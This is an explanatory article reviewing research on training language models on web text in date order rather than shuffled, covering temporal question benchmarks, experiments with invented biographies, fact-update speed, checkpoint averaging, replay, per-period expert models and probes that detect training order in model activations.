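The Kyutai team gave the same questions to released base models from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. All of them did worse as the questions became more recent, and many scored close to chance on questions for 2024. With cloze scoring, the final chronological model beat models of similar size on older questions and much larger models on questions from 2023 onwards.

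The researchers see the same pattern here as in their shuffled model and attribute it to the common practice of shuffling training data. Shuffling may well be the cause, but earlier cutoffs could account for part of the decline. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, so the fairest comparison would be with the chronological checkpoint for 2023. The cutoffs are a weaker explanation for low scores on 2022 or early 2023, since the training data of several of these models extend well past those periods.

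The released models also differ from Kyutai's in their training text, data filtering, and training length. The comparison shows that the decline is common, but the matched pair is much better evidence about its cause.

### The named year or the newest answer

A chronologically trained model could do well on 2024 questions just by giving the newest answer it has learned, whatever year the question names.

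KairosQA's prompts put five solved examples before each question about 2024, including one about the footballer Bilal El Khannouss and his club, Leicester City. The examples also name 2024, which gives the model plenty of help with the date. The model might do worse on a question that mentions the year only once, as a user's question normally would.

The final model's scores are some evidence that it does not simply prefer the newest answer. Questions about 2025 have no later answers among their options, so a model with that preference should do best on them, but the final model scored about the same for 2023, 2024 and 2025. However, it had seen the least text about 2025, which could have cancelled out the advantage of such a preference.

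A model can score above 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, on older questions without using the year. Suppose that over eight years a team has one coach for four years and two others for two years each. A model that names the long-serving coach every time is right half the time. Long-lasting answers are correct for more questions, so a model that ignores the year and picks the most familiar name could score well above chance. This may explain some of the final model's 34.1% for 2018.

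Annual prizes provide a cleaner test, since the winner usually changes every time. One KairosQA question is about the insect of the year in 2024, and the wrong options include the winners for 2022, 2023 and 2025. A model biased towards the newest answer would tend to pick the 2025 winner, while one that confuses neighbouring years should pick the 2023 and 2025 winners about equally often. Awards make up about a fifth of KairosQA, so counting how often the model chose each wrong option would be quite informative. The scores alone are good evidence that chronological training makes recent answers easier to recall, but weaker evidence that the model connects them with the right years.

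### Biographies in date order

Zhao and Zhu (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Specialists Learn Faster*, training models on identical sets of invented biographies and changing only the order. Chronological training did produce models that knew the latest facts and performed poorly on other years.

The smallest models trained on records of 24,000 people, each of whom appears in 1,000 short records dated between 2000 and 2024. Each record gives the person's birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Birthdays never change, while employers change about ten times. The chronological version puts each person's records in date order, and the shuffled version puts all the records in random order. The models had 110 to 682 million weights and went through the records five times.

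When the records included their year, the chronological models did well on questions about the period they had just trained on but soon lost the ability to answer questions about earlier periods. This happened on every pass. The shuffled models could answer dated questions about all periods, even during the first pass.

#### How much the year helps

Both versions contain the same records, so the total error that training tries to reduce is the same for any given set of weights. But a model learns from a small part of the text at a time, and the order determines what is useful within that part. Zhao and Zhu measure how much the year helps there:

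I(V; Y | I) = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

V is the value to predict, such as an employer, and Y is the year. The I after the vertical bar identifies the fact, such as one person's employer, while the I at the start stands for information. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The result is how many bits of uncertainty about V the year removes once the fact is identified.

Suppose a stretch of shuffled text contains equal numbers of sentences saying that James Borrego coached the Hornets in 2020 and that Lee coached them in 2025. Without the year, the two names are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the year removes all of it, so I(V; Y | I) is 1 bit. In a stretch of chronological text from 2020, every sentence names Borrego, so there is no uncertainty to remove. I(V; Y | I) is then 0, and the model gains nothing by using the year.

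In the chronological biographies, about 99% of a person's consecutive records gave the same values, compared with about 20% after shuffling. The year cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so the total uncertainty is an upper limit for the measure. For the smallest chronological model, that limit was 0.01 bits per record, while the measured value for its shuffled counterpart was 0.69 bits.

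The chronological model still processed the year. Zhao and Zhu asked 115 questions about earlier years whose answers had since changed, then copied in parts of the model's internal state from the same questions about 2024. The year had a strong effect from an early layer onwards in the shuffled model, but a weaker effect that built up gradually in the chronological model.

Web crawls are much less chronological than these biographies because each slice includes older pages. The year is therefore still useful within a single slice, and the old pages repeat older facts. Both could help explain why Kyutai's final model kept a fair amount of older knowledge, scoring only 4.5 points lower for 2018 than for 2024.

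#### Faster updates

Zhao and Zhu then changed individual facts. In one example, they trained a model repeatedly on a sentence saying that a man worked at PepsiCo, until the model gave PepsiCo a higher probability than Google, his old employer. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged.

The chronological models needed 27–58% fewer steps than the shuffled models to replace a fact, and 29–54% fewer to learn a fact about a new person. The largest reduction was in the biggest models trained without dates, which typically needed 118 steps to replace a fact after shuffled training and 49 after chronological training.

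The researchers explain the saving with an approximate formula:

steps ≈ D / (η × A × ‖g‖)

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, ‖g‖ is the size of the first gradient from the new sentence, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. The main advantage of chronological training is a larger gradient.

Predicted and actual steps had a correlation of 0.91 across the models, but the formula can be quite inaccurate for a particular pair. In the smallest models trained with dates, the gap was almost the same for both orders, and the gradient was twice as large after chronological training. That would suggest a saving of about half the steps, but the actual saving was 27%.

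These savings matter to a developer who updates a model often. They do not measure how current the model's answers are before the update, and they apply to updating one fact at a time, whereas a new crawl changes many facts at once.

### Attempts to keep older knowledge

Chronological training would be more attractive if developers could prevent the loss of older facts. The Kyutai team first tried averaging the weights of the yearly checkpoints:

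| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint alone | 34.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Equal average | 29.7% | 26.9% | 25.2% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| Average weighted toward later checkpoints | 32.3% | 31.7% | 33.8% | 33.5% | 29.6% |

None of the averages beat the final checkpoint in any year, even 2018. The weighted average in the last row gave the final checkpoint half the total weight but still scored almost nine points below it on 2025. (The paper states that averaging began with the 2020 checkpoint, but its table also lists coefficients for 2018 and 2019.) Averaging works best when models have similar parameters, and these checkpoints probably differed too much.

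Another experiment replayed older text in the final 30,000 steps, with half the text from 2025 and half from educational pages crawled in 2020. This slightly improved cloze scores on older questions but did not improve the answers the model wrote itself, and it lowered scores for 2021 to 2025. Changing the proportions improved either older or newer knowledge but weakened the other.

Replay worked much better in *TiC-LM*, but Li and colleagues replayed text from all earlier months throughout the updates and measured perplexity. Kyutai replayed educational pages from a single year, and only during the last 5% of training. Those pages may also have contained little about footballers' clubs and other common KairosQA subjects. Kyutai's result is therefore weak evidence against replay in general.

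#### Shuffling the past and ordering the present

Another option is to combine the two orders. Zhao and Zhu trained a small model on biographies, with the older records shuffled and those from 2021 to 2024 in date order. Of their models, only this one did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. It also took 16–44% fewer steps to replace a fact than a model trained on the same records fully shuffled.

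A short stage of further training on a similar mixture raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a released instruction-tuned model, from 42% to 98% on undated questions about current facts. Much of that rise may come from learning the records, whatever their order. Later updates took 1.8 times as many steps when the same records had been shuffled, which is better evidence that order has an effect.

The web equivalent would be to shuffle the snapshots up to, say, 2022 and then train on the later ones in order. The later snapshots also contain old pages, so the separation would be less clean than in the biographies, and it is hard to predict how much of the benefit would remain.

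#### Separate models for separate periods

Faro and colleagues avoided forgetting by never training one model on several periods. For TiMoE, they divided a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu by crawl date into six two-year slices, from 2013–2014 to 2023–2024, and trained a separate model of 480 million weights on each. For a dated question, the system excludes the models from later periods and combines the predictions of the others:

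P(next token) = Σ wₖ × Pₖ(next token)

Here Pₖ is the probability from the model for period k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small separate network can set them based on the text.

On the team's TSQA questions, the TiMoE versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than released Falcon, Qwen and Llama models with around 3 billion parameters. But TiMoE's software used the date to exclude whole models, while the released models only had the year in the prompt. The exclusion helps prevent TiMoE from answering questions about the past with later information. For questions about 2024, all six of its models take part, so the exclusion doesn't make the answers fresher.

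The scoring may also have affected the result. According to the paper, it compares only the probability of each option's last token. If a model has already received "Steve", the probability of "Clifford" mostly shows how well it can complete the name, which is a poor test of whether it knows who coached the team.

On eight general tests, the best versions of TiMoE averaged 49.6%, while a single model trained on all the text averaged 52.5%. Each specialist was trained on only part of the corpus, and the newest slice was among the smallest, with 9.8 billion tokens compared with 24.8 billion for 2017–2018. Faro and colleagues add that older pages within each slice can leave current facts underrepresented. Separate training preserves each period's knowledge but does not make up for the shortage of text about recent events.

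### Traces of training order inside a model

A model's internal state can reveal when it learned something. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) trained a small Llama 3.2 model on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. The researchers replaced every name with a made-up one so the model could not draw on what it already knew.

They then looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. When they averaged these for each set and plotted the averages, the six points fell on a nearly straight line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last about 90% of the time, even for people the probe had not been trained on.

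Training again on an earlier set moved that set to the most recent end of the line, so the signal depends more on the latest exposure than the first. The signal persisted after 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, when the probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the sets were mixed from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

A signal like this might help a chronologically trained model give the newer of two answers. The experiment does not test this, because each person's facts stayed the same. With extra training, the model could identify which stage a person came from about 80% of the time, but there is no evidence that it used this information unprompted.

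OLMo 2's two-stage pre-training is a less controlled example. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and found that the current year implied by its verb tenses stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage. In the second stage, it moved to 2023 or 2024 and stayed there through instruction tuning. Verb tenses in the second-stage corpus also implied a later year, so the corpus's content may matter as much as its position in training.

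The model's factual knowledge did not shift as clearly as its grammar. Two tests designed to infer the current year from factual answers gave no clear result, and the OLMo 2 base models rarely gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data. A small amount of newer text at the end of training may therefore change the year implied by a model's grammar but leave many of its answers out of date.
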